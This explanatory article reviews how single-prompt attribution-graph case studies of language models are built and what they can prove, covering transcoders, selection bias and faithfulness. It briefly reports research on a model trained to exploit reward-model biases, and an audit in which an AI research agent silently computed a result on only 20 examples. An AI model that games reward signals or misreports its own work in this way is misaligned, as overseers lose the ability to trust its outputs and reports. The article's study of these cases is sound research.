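# Evidential Standards for Single-Prompt Mechanistic Case Studies of Language Model Behavior

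## What is a single-prompt mechanistic case study, and how is it made?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behavior by working out its internal computation. A single-prompt mechanistic case study, or case study for short, does this for one input. Researchers choose a prompt, record the model's internal activity while it answers, and write an account of the steps that led from the prompt to the output.

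The best-known examples come from two companion papers that the AI company Anthropic published on March 27, 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it mainly to a small 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, and reports ten investigations. One follows the model as it finishes a rhyming couplet, another as it adds two numbers, and a third as it begins to give dangerous instructions that it would normally refuse.

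### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and produces its output one token at a time. Claude and most of its competitors are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads that list and adds to it. At any depth, the residual stream therefore equals the encoding of the input plus the sum of everything that earlier layers added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers can split this sum into its parts and ask how much each one contributed.

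Each layer has two components, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, called the attention pattern, and copies information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The MLP transforms the information within each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

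Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share them. Because a reader can learn very little from a list of active neurons, the methods behind case studies start by replacing neurons with units that are easier to name.

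### Building a readable substitute

The replacement units are features, which are learned units that are each active on few inputs and often correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas". To obtain these features, researchers train a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input while keeping only a few of the transcoder's own units active at once. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace circuits, which are sets of connected components that produce a behavior.

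A per-layer transcoder covers one layer. Its drawback, as Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, explain, is that similar features tend to appear in many layers, so the resulting diagram fills up with near-duplicates. Anthropic's researchers used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

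$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and the matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds what each of those features writes to layer $\ell$. Training lowers two penalties together. One is the squared difference between the reconstruction and the real MLP output, and the other grows as more features become active, which pushes the CLT toward using few of them. Nobody specifies in advance what the features should mean.

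The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and even a much smaller one takes substantial compute and storage to train. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT of about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), with 300 million tokens of text. The run took 17 hours on eight high-end GPUs, and the stored activations filled about 4 terabytes after compression. Researchers train a CLT once per model and can then use it to trace any number of prompts.

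Researchers use the trained CLT to build a replacement model, in which CLT features replace the original model's MLP neurons and the attention layers are unchanged. The replacement model only approximates the original and often predicts a different next token, so researchers build a closer copy, called the local replacement model, to study a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalization denominators (the numbers by which layers rescale their inputs), and hold both fixed. Then, at each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the CLT's reconstruction.

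The local replacement model is built to reproduce the original model's output exactly on the prompt being studied, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the output by the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. The replacement model is called "local" because a different prompt needs new error terms and attention patterns.

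### From substitute to graph

The attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on the chosen prompt. Its nodes are of four kinds: the input tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens, and the error nodes, which stand for whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. Each edge carries a number for the direct influence of a source node $s$ on a target node $t$:

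$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two features. The weight is called "virtual" because the model doesn't store it. Researchers compute it by summing over every direct route from source to target, both within the residual stream at one position and through attention to another position. A feature's total input, before its activation threshold applies, is the sum of its incoming edges.

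As an example with invented numbers, suppose a "Dallas" feature has activation 5 and a virtual weight of 0.4 to a "Texas" feature. The edge between them then has weight 5 × 0.4 = 2. If a "state" feature adds 0.5 and nothing else contributes, the "Texas" feature receives 2.5 in total. Its activation is 2.5 if its threshold is below that value, and zero otherwise.

This bookkeeping works only if influence is linear, so that doubling a source's activation exactly doubles its contribution. Influence is not linear in the original model. An attention head computes its pattern from the residual stream and uses that pattern to copy information out of the same stream. A change in an earlier feature can therefore alter both the information and the weights that determine how much of it moves, and the two effects multiply. Once researchers fix the pattern at its recorded values, the head only multiplies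 its input by constants and adds up the results, which is linear. Fixing the normalization denominators removes another nonlinearity. CLT features replace the MLPs, so the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold.

Because the method freezes attention patterns, the graph shows what information attention carried from one position to another but not why attention went to that position. Ameisen and colleagues saw this when the small model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mostly through the attention patterns.

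A raw graph is too big to read. Roughly a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can yield millions of edges. Researchers prune the graph with an algorithm that keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, including indirect influence through other nodes. At the default settings used by Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behavior explained by 20 percent. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

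### Naming, grouping and testing

Researchers do most of the next stage by hand. To label a feature, they look at text passages that strongly activate it and at the output tokens it promotes. Features in early layers are often easy to label because they respond to a particular word, and features in late layers because they promote a particular next token. Middle-layer features are more abstract, and labeling them may require looking at their neighbors in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but found human ones more reliable.

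Researchers then merge features that appear to play the same role into supernodes, which become the boxes of the published diagram. In the acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features influence the same later nodes, so they go into one box. The right grouping depends on the prompt and on the claim the researcher wants to make. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

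This work takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt, according to an estimate repeated in *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Attempts to automate this stage followed in 2026. *ADAG* presents software that clusters features into supernodes and writes descriptions of them, although its experiments trace MLP neurons rather than transcoder features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses language models for the labeling.

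The findings so far concern only the substitute, so the last step, intervention, returns to the original model. Researchers run it on the same prompt, change the activation of one supernode partway through, and measure the effect on the other supernodes and the output. Inhibition sets a group of features to a negative multiple of its usual activation, and injection adds features that were not active. Because a CLT feature writes to many layers, researchers apply the change across a range of layers and prevent knock-on effects within that range. They also hold the attention patterns at their recorded values. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment follows automatically from this setup, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output.

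### A worked example: the capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with an unfinished sentence, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98 percent as the next word. A person would answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model could have done the same, or it could have memorized a similar sentence and skipped the intermediate step. The case study is meant to find out which happened.

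The researchers sorted the important features into six supernodes. Three of them, "capital", "state" and "Dallas", reflect words in the prompt. The "capital" group contains four features most active on the exact word and some more general ones, such as a feature that responds to phrases for "capital" in several languages. The "Texas" group collects features for various Texas-related contexts, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. The last two, "say a capital" and "say Austin", contain features that promote certain output tokens. Labeling takes judgment. For example, one feature in the "say Austin" group is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, and the researchers placed it there because its strongest direct effect is to promote the token "Austin".

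In the graph, the "Dallas" features, with some help from "state", activate the "Texas" features. In parallel, the "capital" features activate "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" together then raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" group. The graph also has an edge directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin", bypassing "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues call this a shortcut and conclude that two-step and shortcut reasoning coexist on this prompt.

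They fixed the labels and groupings before running any interventions, then inhibited the supernodes one at a time, setting each to minus two times its normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced the "Texas" and "say Austin" supernodes to zero, while the others kept at least 88 percent of their activity. The model's top answers became the capitals of other states, "Albany" (34 percent) and "Sacramento" (33 percent). When "say a capital" was inhibited, the top answer was "Texas", at 76 percent. Inhibiting "state" had little effect, and "Austin" stayed at 91 percent.

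Inhibiting the "Texas" group lowered the probability of "Austin" to 6 percent, as the graph predicts, but the probability spread over words such as "located" (8 percent) and "not" (7 percent) instead of moving to other capitals. From the simplified diagram, one would expect much the same outcome as for "Dallas", since "say a capital" was still active.

Inhibition can show that a group of features matters, but a sharper test is to predict a specific new answer and see if it appears. The researchers traced a second prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is", and found a graph of the same shape, with "California" features in place of "Texas" features. They then inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and injected the "California" features. The model answered "Sacramento" with 97 percent probability. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports four more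 swaps of this kind.

| Features injected in place of "Texas" | City in the prompt that supplied them | Injection strength | Top answer to the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

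All five swaps produced the predicted city, which is hard to explain unless the model uses something like the state as an intermediate step. The places that are not U.S. states needed four times the injection strength, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanism used in the Dallas prompt.

### Who does this work, and why they call it biology

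Claude's parameters are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the Dallas study on the model Anthropic used, but they can repeat the method on open-weight models. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship program released Circuit Tracer, a software library that first covered one small model each from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families and later added Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The research group EleutherAI published its own library. The website Neuronpedia lets anyone generate a graph in a browser. When Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations reviewed these efforts, they counted more than 7,000 graphs made there.

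Their review includes a Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B, a far weaker model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", "Texas" features became active first and "say Austin" features followed, again with shortcut paths alongside. Two unrelated models therefore show a similar pattern, at least on prompts about Dallas. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines a behavior that earlier work had already explained. GPT-2, an old and small model, completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The graph differed somewhat from the earlier explanation. Some features were active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and others promoted large numbers whatever the input was. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with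 this task.

Anthropic's paper uses a comparison with biology throughout to explain what kind of knowledge to expect. Evolution is a simple process that produces intricate organisms, and a simple training procedure likewise produces mechanisms that no engineer designed. Lindsey and colleagues liken their method to a microscope, features to cells, and the graph to a wiring diagram of a brain. They call the likeness loose, because a cell is well defined and their notion of a feature is still fuzzy. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues conclude that research should often begin with observation, making as few assumptions as possible, and cite the cataloguing of finch beaks that preceded the theory of evolution. On this view, a case study is an observation that suggests a hypothesis, which follow-up experiments have to test.

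### How this differs from older circuit analysis

Earlier work on circuits tried to explain how a model performs a task rather than how it produces a single answer. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a minimal subgraph of the model's computation that executes a specific task. A well-studied task is indirect object identification, in which the model has to work out which of two named people receives something. Researchers write a dataset of such sentences, search for the smallest set of attention heads and MLP layers that can do the task, and judge the result by how well those components alone recover the model's performance over the dataset. Barez and colleagues call this capability-level discovery, as opposed to query-level discovery, which traces features on a single input. The older approach uses coarser components and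 requires someone to define the task beforehand, but its claims cover many prompts. An attribution graph needs no task definition and gives much finer detail, but only about one run of the model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe such graphs as "execution traces". They note that a graph can show how the model computes 57 + 39 but cannot directly show how it computes x + y.

Critics of single-prompt case studies object that researchers pick the prompts by hand, that the tracing runs on an imperfect substitute for the model, that part of the computation stays unexplained, and that a mechanism found on one input may not operate on others.

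## What can a hand-picked prompt prove?

Hand-picking a prompt matters for some conclusions but not for others. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a clinical note about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Told to name the one other symptom worth asking about, the model answered "visual disturbances". In the attribution graph, features for the patient's condition activate features for preeclampsia, a serious disorder of pregnancy that the note never names, and these activate features for further signs of preeclampsia, including visual problems. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder disorders that appeared in the graph as alternative diagnoses.

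A reader could draw four different claims from this:

- Existence: Claude 3.5 Haiku contains a mechanism that runs from symptoms to an unnamed diagnosis, and from there to a question.
- Production: this mechanism produced this answer to this prompt.
- Prevalence: the model usually handles clinical questions this way.
- Exclusivity: nothing else in the model mattered to the answer.

One prompt is enough to show that a mechanism exists in a model, even if researchers chose that prompt because they expected to find the mechanism there. Similarly, a botanist who finds one orchid on an island has shown that the orchid grows there, even if she searched only the likeliest valley. But she could have misidentified the plant. Researchers can make the same mistake, because they identify a mechanism using labels that people wrote, a substitute model, and interventions that connect the substitute to the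 original. The claim that the mechanism exists is therefore only as strong as the evidence from that one prompt.

Whether a hand-picked prompt is enough evidence also depends on how much the mechanism's name implies. Lindsey and colleagues compared a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and found features for familiar names that suppress a default tendency to decline the question. Two prompts can support that description, but not the much broader claim that the model is aware of the limits of its knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism reflects such awareness or only a guess based on how familiar a name is.

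A single case can also refute a generalization. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it got the answer. The model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The attribution graph instead contained one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. If that graph is right, this one prompt is enough to show that a model's account of its own arithmetic is not always accurate.

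One case can also support the production claim, because the claim concerns only that case. But a mechanism can contribute to an output without being the main reason for it. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to cater to supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favored chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate" with 49 percent probability. Features for reward-model biases pushed toward that answer, and inhibiting them changed the top answer to "Vegetables". According to the graph, though, this path was weak, and ordinary recipe features with no connection to reward models pushed harder toward chocolate. The inhibition experiment alone could have made a minor contributor look like the whole explanation.

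One success shows that a mechanism occurs, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues describe three more clinical prompts. In two, an unnamed diagnosis again links the symptoms to the suggested question. In the third, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, they could not tell from the graph whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses it represented. They chose these prompts too, so the three clear cases out of four can't be used to estimate how often the model works this way.

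No single case can show that the identified path is the only one behind a behavior, and studies using this method usually find evidence of others. Lindsey and colleagues found several paths at work on almost every prompt they investigated, and on the clinical prompts some looked more medically sound than others. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem across the field, where it is hard to tell whether an identified computation is sufficient for a behavior or is one of several that jointly produce it. Safety auditors most need to rule out other paths, because an auditor who has found an innocent reason for an answer wants to know that a worse one didn't also contribute. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their present method would quite likely miss the computation that matters for safety.

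### What the authors claim for their examples

Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" and concede that the cases are "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". They suspect that similar mechanisms operate on other prompts but say they cannot guarantee it. Their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this figure is hard to quantify precisely.

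The other three quarters of the prompts were not a random sample, because the method tends to fail on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, on obscure names and disguised wording, and on reasoning spread over many tokens with no single crucial one. It also reveals little when the model copies a word from earlier in the prompt, or when the question is why the model did *not* do something. The published cases therefore come from the short, clear prompts on which the method works best.

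The researchers took some precautions against fooling themselves. They fixed labels and groupings before measuring any effects, and they tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing a case, so that a successful experiment could not be the reason for choosing it. They also published results that didn't fit. For example, activating the "unknown name" features on the Michael Jordan prompt did not make the model decline the question, even at strengths that broke its output.

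Lindsey and colleagues argue that attribution graphs help researchers discover mechanisms. A researcher who already suspects a mechanism can test for it with simpler tools, but has to think of it first, and they expect this to become the hardest step as models grow more capable. They report that a trained researcher can often spot the key mechanisms in an attribution graph in under ten minutes. They think qualitative investigations of this kind are the best way to judge a method, just as a microscope's usefulness depends on the discoveries people make with it.

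They then ask whether their studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed. Their "subjective answer is yes", though they add that they did not preregister hypotheses or run a blinded comparison. That is, they did not write down their guesses before seeing any graph, or have judges compare guesses with descriptions from graphs without knowing which were which. This admission concerns only surprise and doesn't mean that the interventions were unplanned. Some evidence supports their answer, since they expected the model to improvise its rhymes and found signs of planning instead.

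The microscope comparison is a better argument for the tool's value than for any particular observation made with it. A good microscope can still give a misleading view of a given slide, so scientists have other people look too. Outsiders can't trace Haiku on their own prompts, so they can't check how the choice of prompts affected the results.

The paper also makes some claims that go beyond existence. Its introduction says that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally, which is a claim about prevalence that the Dallas study and a handful of similar ones cannot support. The researchers did more to support another general claim, that the model's middle layers use representations shared between languages. They measured how often the same features were active on paragraphs and their translations, and compared this with unrelated paragraphs.

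### Where the choices enter

Critics who speak of cherry-picking usually mean the choice of prompt. That is only the first of several decisions between a model and a published diagram:

- The prompt. Researchers may try several wordings or several examples of a behavior before one gives a readable graph.
- The target token. A graph explains one output token, so someone must decide which word of a long answer carries the behavior. When the model trained on reward-model biases ended a list of law schools by urging the user to call 911, the researchers traced the first word after the list.
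- The feature labels. In a study of Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues put into the "Michael Jordan" group a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They did so because it shared the aspect that mattered on that prompt.
- The supernodes. Researchers group features to suit the claim. Ameisen and colleagues did not try to measure how coherent the groups are and leave readers to judge.
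- The part of the graph to show. For one acronym prompt, the pruned graph has 27, 55, 137 or 236 nodes, depending on the pruning threshold. Researchers then draw a still smaller diagram from it. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behavior these diagrams account for, since the diagrams leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as those that register that a prompt is about math.

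Researchers also choose the layer range and strength of an intervention. In the acronym study, they used the range with the largest effect on the output.

Each decision is reasonable on its own, but the objection is that their effects add up. Even honest researchers who make these decisions while looking for a coherent explanation will tend to find one, because they can put every ambiguous feature in the group where it fits best. Readers see only one prompt, one grouping and one diagram, so they can't tell how many others would have led to a different explanation or none. On this view, a neat diagram is weak evidence of how the model works.

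*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, argues that a skeptical reader cannot tell from any single claim about a mechanism whether the researcher has found it or fitted a story to noise. It proposes fixing numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim that misses its threshold has failed and nobody can quietly restate it in a weaker form. The study credits this rule with some of its most useful results, including the finding that attribution patching, a quick way to estimate the effect of an intervention, gave estimates that ran opposite to the measured effects late in training.

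*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) lists what a falsifiable claim about a mechanism needs, which is a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success and failure. In the Dallas study, swapping "Texas" for "California" meets the last condition well, because the model would either answer "Sacramento" or not. The result of inhibiting "Texas" is harder to judge, because "Austin" nearly vanished but no other capital replaced it. Without a criterion set beforehand, one researcher could count that as a confirmation and another as a partial failure.

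There is direct evidence of unreported selection in interpretability research, although not from attribution graphs. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated system that audits interpretability projects by running their code. In one project, an AI research agent had calculated a correlation on only the first 20 examples without reporting this. The most common consistency failure in the audit was a missing test of statistical significance. In 23.3 percent of checks, the code did not match the stated plan. Such an audit needs the code and the full dataset. For a hand-built case study, the equivalent would be a log of every prompt tried and every grouping considered.

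### Why the missing denominator matters

Lindsey and colleagues report the fraction of prompts that yielded satisfying insight, but not how many prompts they tried or how many satisfying explanations later failed an intervention. These numbers matter because a false explanation can also be satisfying, and the share of published explanations that are false depends on how many true and false ones the search turned up.

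Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers trace 100 prompts. Twenty give true explanations and five give false ones that are just as satisfying, so a quarter of the prompts succeed, as in Anthropic's paper. The researchers then test all 25 explanations with interventions and publish those that pass. If the test passes 90 percent of the true explanations and 30 percent of the false ones, they publish on average 18 true and 1.5 false, so about 8 percent of the published explanations are false. If it passes 90 percent of both, they publish on average 18 true and 4.5 false, so 20 percent are false, the same share as before testing. Testing lowers that share only if true explanations pass more often than false ones, however impressive each pass looks.

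In general, with $T$ true and $F$ false stories, and pass rates $p$ for true and $q$ for false ones,

$$\text{false share} = \frac{Fq}{Tp + Fq}$$

The one-quarter figure fixes only the sum of $T$ and $F$. Another mix gives the same quarter and a very different result:

| Satisfying stories from 100 prompts | Test passes 90% of true and 30% of false stories | Test passes 90% of both |
|---|---|---|
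| 20 true, 5 false | 8% of published stories are false | 20% |
| 10 true, 15 false | 33% | 60% |

For fewer than 5 percent of published stories to be false, the test could pass at most about 19 percent of false stories in the first mix and about 3 percent in the second. This is harder to achieve if researchers can run the test at three settings and report whichever works. A false story with a 30 percent chance of passing each time would then have a 66 percent chance of passing at least once, assuming the tries are independent. In the first mix, this would raise the share of published stories that are false from 8 to 14 percent.

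Nobody knows the true values of these quantities for attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their tools on randomly sampled prompts, for example by checking how often the replacement model predicts the same next token as the original. This guards against hand-picking when evaluating the tools, but it doesn't measure how often a person's explanation is true. The pass rate for false explanations can in principle be measured. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a post about a different way of testing explanations, describes a suitable design. The post builds an artificial computation that performs a known task, such as sorting a list, then alters the correct explanation and checks whether the test still accepts it.

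The calculation also assumes that a story is either true or false. Many will be partly right, as in the chocolate case. A diagram can be true as an existence claim but false as a complete account, so the same published cases can have a low error rate by the first standard and a high one by the second.

### The dispute over single patients

Psychologists have argued for decades about what one case can show. Cognitive neuropsychology tries to infer how the normal mind is organized from what people lose after brain damage. Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, argued that only studies of single patients support such inferences, and Caramazza and McCloskey (1988) defended the position again in *The case for single-patient studies*. Two patients with the same diagnosis rarely have the same damage, so a group average may not describe any patient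 in the group. Generalizing from one patient to everyone assumes that damage can disable one component and spare others, that people share roughly the same mental architecture, and that damage removes functions without creating new ones.

Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989), in *The case against the case against group studies*, rejected the claim that researchers must study single patients rather than groups. They considered the choice between the two unprofitable and thought it more useful to ask how best to form abstractions that matter to theory. Other critics raised a version of the denominator problem. Some patients cannot recognize faces but can still read, and others show the reverse, which suggests that the brain handles the two abilities separately. But most patients with comparable damage who have lost both abilities never appear in the literature. Without knowing how many there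 are, nobody can tell whether the patients who lost only one ability are evidence of separate systems or the extremes of a wide distribution.

One compromise was the case series, in which researchers give many patients the same tests, keep each person's results separate, and look at how the scores are distributed and what varies with them. The equivalent for language models would be a set of prompts chosen by a stated rule, with a separate graph for each.

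The argument against averaging also applies well to language models. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes experiments on steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average effect rose smoothly as the steering became stronger. But the effect varied widely between questions, and steering had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of them. A researcher who saw only the average would have missed this, so studies of many prompts still need to look closely at each one.

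Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend small samples in psychology on related grounds. After several well-known findings failed to replicate, many psychologists recommended testing more participants. Smith and Little reply that larger samples do not fix weak measurement, weak theory or poor experimental control. They favor designs that test a few people thoroughly, so that each participant in effect repeats the experiment. The point about measurement also applies to attribution graphs, because if a transcoder misses an important feature, or a label is wrong, the same error can recur on a thousand prompts.

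Their defense does not cover a single prompt, though. The model naturally corresponds to a participant, and a prompt to a trial. Studying one model is then the kind of small-sample design they recommend only if the researchers run many prompts on it. A single-prompt case study has one participant and one trial. Running the same prompt again adds nothing, because the fixed weights produce the same activations and output probabilities each time. New evidence about generality has to come from new prompts or new interventions.

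Language models differ from patients in how freely researchers can experiment on them. Caramazza writes in *What is Cognitive Neuropsychology Good For?* that cognitive neuropsychology is "limited to the study of experiments of nature". Researchers wait for a stroke or an injury, cannot repeat it, and may never meet another patient with the same damage. Anyone who has a model's parameters can rerun the model exactly, undo any intervention, and test it on as many new inputs as they like.

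Neuropsychologists have to assume that different patients share a cognitive architecture, but every prompt to a language model passes through the same weights, so the "Texas" features found on one prompt also exist on the next. Researchers still have to check whether those features become active on each new prompt and do the same job there. A neuropsychologist can often study only one patient, whereas researchers studying a language model are limited mostly by time. Reading each new graph takes a person hours, though repeating a finished intervention on another prompt takes very little time.

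## Does the replacement model compute the answer the way the real model does?

An attribution graph shows the steps of the local replacement model, so it explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer only if both models use the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues call this property mechanistic faithfulness. Tracing more prompts does not show whether the models share these steps, because every graph relies on the same transcoder.

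### Why matching outputs is weak evidence

Two different programs can return the same result. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a short preliminary note, gives sorting algorithms as the standard example. Many algorithms can sort a list, and you can't tell from the sorted list which one was used.

Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks the field underestimated this problem when it moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in a model. A poor one may be hard to interpret, but it is only meant to describe what information is present there. A transcoder is meant to describe a computation, and it can produce the right output through a different computation from the model's.

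The local replacement model matches the original by design, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the answer the same way. Even a CLT with random weights would match perfectly, though its error terms would be larger.

The plain replacement model has no error terms, so comparing it with the original is a real test, but only of its outputs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compared circuits in models of four sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and found no circuits of a certain kind in the smallest. The replacement model for that size chose the same next token as the original 98.7 percent of the time, and the study concludes that this rules out a poor transcoder as the reason the circuits were missing. Agreement that high does make a gross failure unlikely, but the study was about internal steps, and a transcoder could reach the same tokens by different steps.

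In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) sort claims about features into six levels. They distinguish the claim that a substitute can stand in for part of a model from a causal explanation, and they hold that the strongest claims need an intervention and a measured change in behavior. They also cite evidence that good scores can mislead, because sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

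### The measured gaps

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on their 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and most of their faithfulness figures come from the 18-layer model.

| Measure | Model and CLT size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model's top next token is the same as the original's | 18-layer model, 10 million features | 50% of test prompts |
| Average reconstruction error | 18-layer model, 10 million features | about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token |
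| Average reconstruction error | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features | 21.7%, with 235 features active per token |
| Agreement one layer after a perturbation | 18-layer model | cosine similarity about 0.8, normalized error about 0.4 |

The 50 percent figure comes from a deliberately hard test and is not an overall agreement rate. The researchers sampled random passages and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which removed the near-certain tokens, where agreement should be easier. Errors also build up across layers, because each layer's features read activations that the earlier replaced layers have already distorted, while the CLT was trained only on undistorted activations.

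Haiku's CLT has nearly twice the reconstruction error of the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, despite having three times as many features, so the best-known case studies use the less accurate replacement model. Open CLTs have reconstruction error in a similar range. Those that Draye and colleagues trained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain about 70 to 80 percent of the variance in MLP outputs.

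The perturbation test comes closest to measuring faithfulness directly. The researchers held attention patterns fixed in the original model and its local replacement model, then changed the activations of both in the same way at one token position. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones and compared the result between the two models. Since the models agree exactly before the perturbation, any difference comes from how they respond to it.

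Cosine similarity measures whether two changes point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Normalized error is the squared size of the mismatch as a share of the squared size of the true change. The two figures in the table fit together. If two changes have cosine similarity $c$, the smallest normalized error that any rescaling could achieve is

$$1 - c^2 = 1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

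The measured error was about 0.4, so one layer after the perturbation, most of the mismatch was in direction rather than size.

The match gets worse over more layers. The direction of the change drifts gradually, while its size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size goes wrong because the local replacement model holds normalization denominators fixed, whereas the original model recomputes them and so scales down a change that has grown too large. Larger CLTs reconstruct activations more accurately but were less faithful, doing slightly worse on direction and much worse on size.

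Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their predictions are reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later. Their graphs predicted the effects of removing single features fairly well. But a case study usually traces a chain from an early layer, where the model processes a word, to a late layer, where it produces an answer. The perturbation test gives the least support to claims that span so many layers.

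### How a transcoder can invent a feature

Nobody knows the true computation inside Haiku, so researchers also study tiny models that they design themselves. Olah used a layer that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Two units per number are enough to do this exactly:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

$\text{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Olah trained a transcoder on random lists whose entries were either zero or a number between −1 and 1, and the transcoder recovered almost exactly these units.

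He then changed only the training data, so that one list, with 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else, made up 5 percent of the examples. The transcoder learned a new feature that was active on this list and wrote out the whole list at once. Its ordinary features for the first three places shifted so that they were no longer active on this list. The original layer treats the list like any other, so the transcoder had memorized something that the model had not.

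The transcoder memorizes the special list because doing so reduces its sparsity penalty. Handling the list the original way takes three active features, while the memorization feature does it with one. Olah found that such features depend on the product of how often the example repeats and how strongly training favors sparsity.

Both methods give the same answer on the special list but different answers when the input changes slightly. Suppose, with invented weights, that the memorization feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three places. For the input (1, 1, 1), it correctly writes 1 three times. If the first number rises to 1.1, the correct output is (1.1, 1, 1), but the feature writes (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). An attribution graph built from this transcoder would show the first output depending on all three inputs, although in the original layer it depends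 only on the first.

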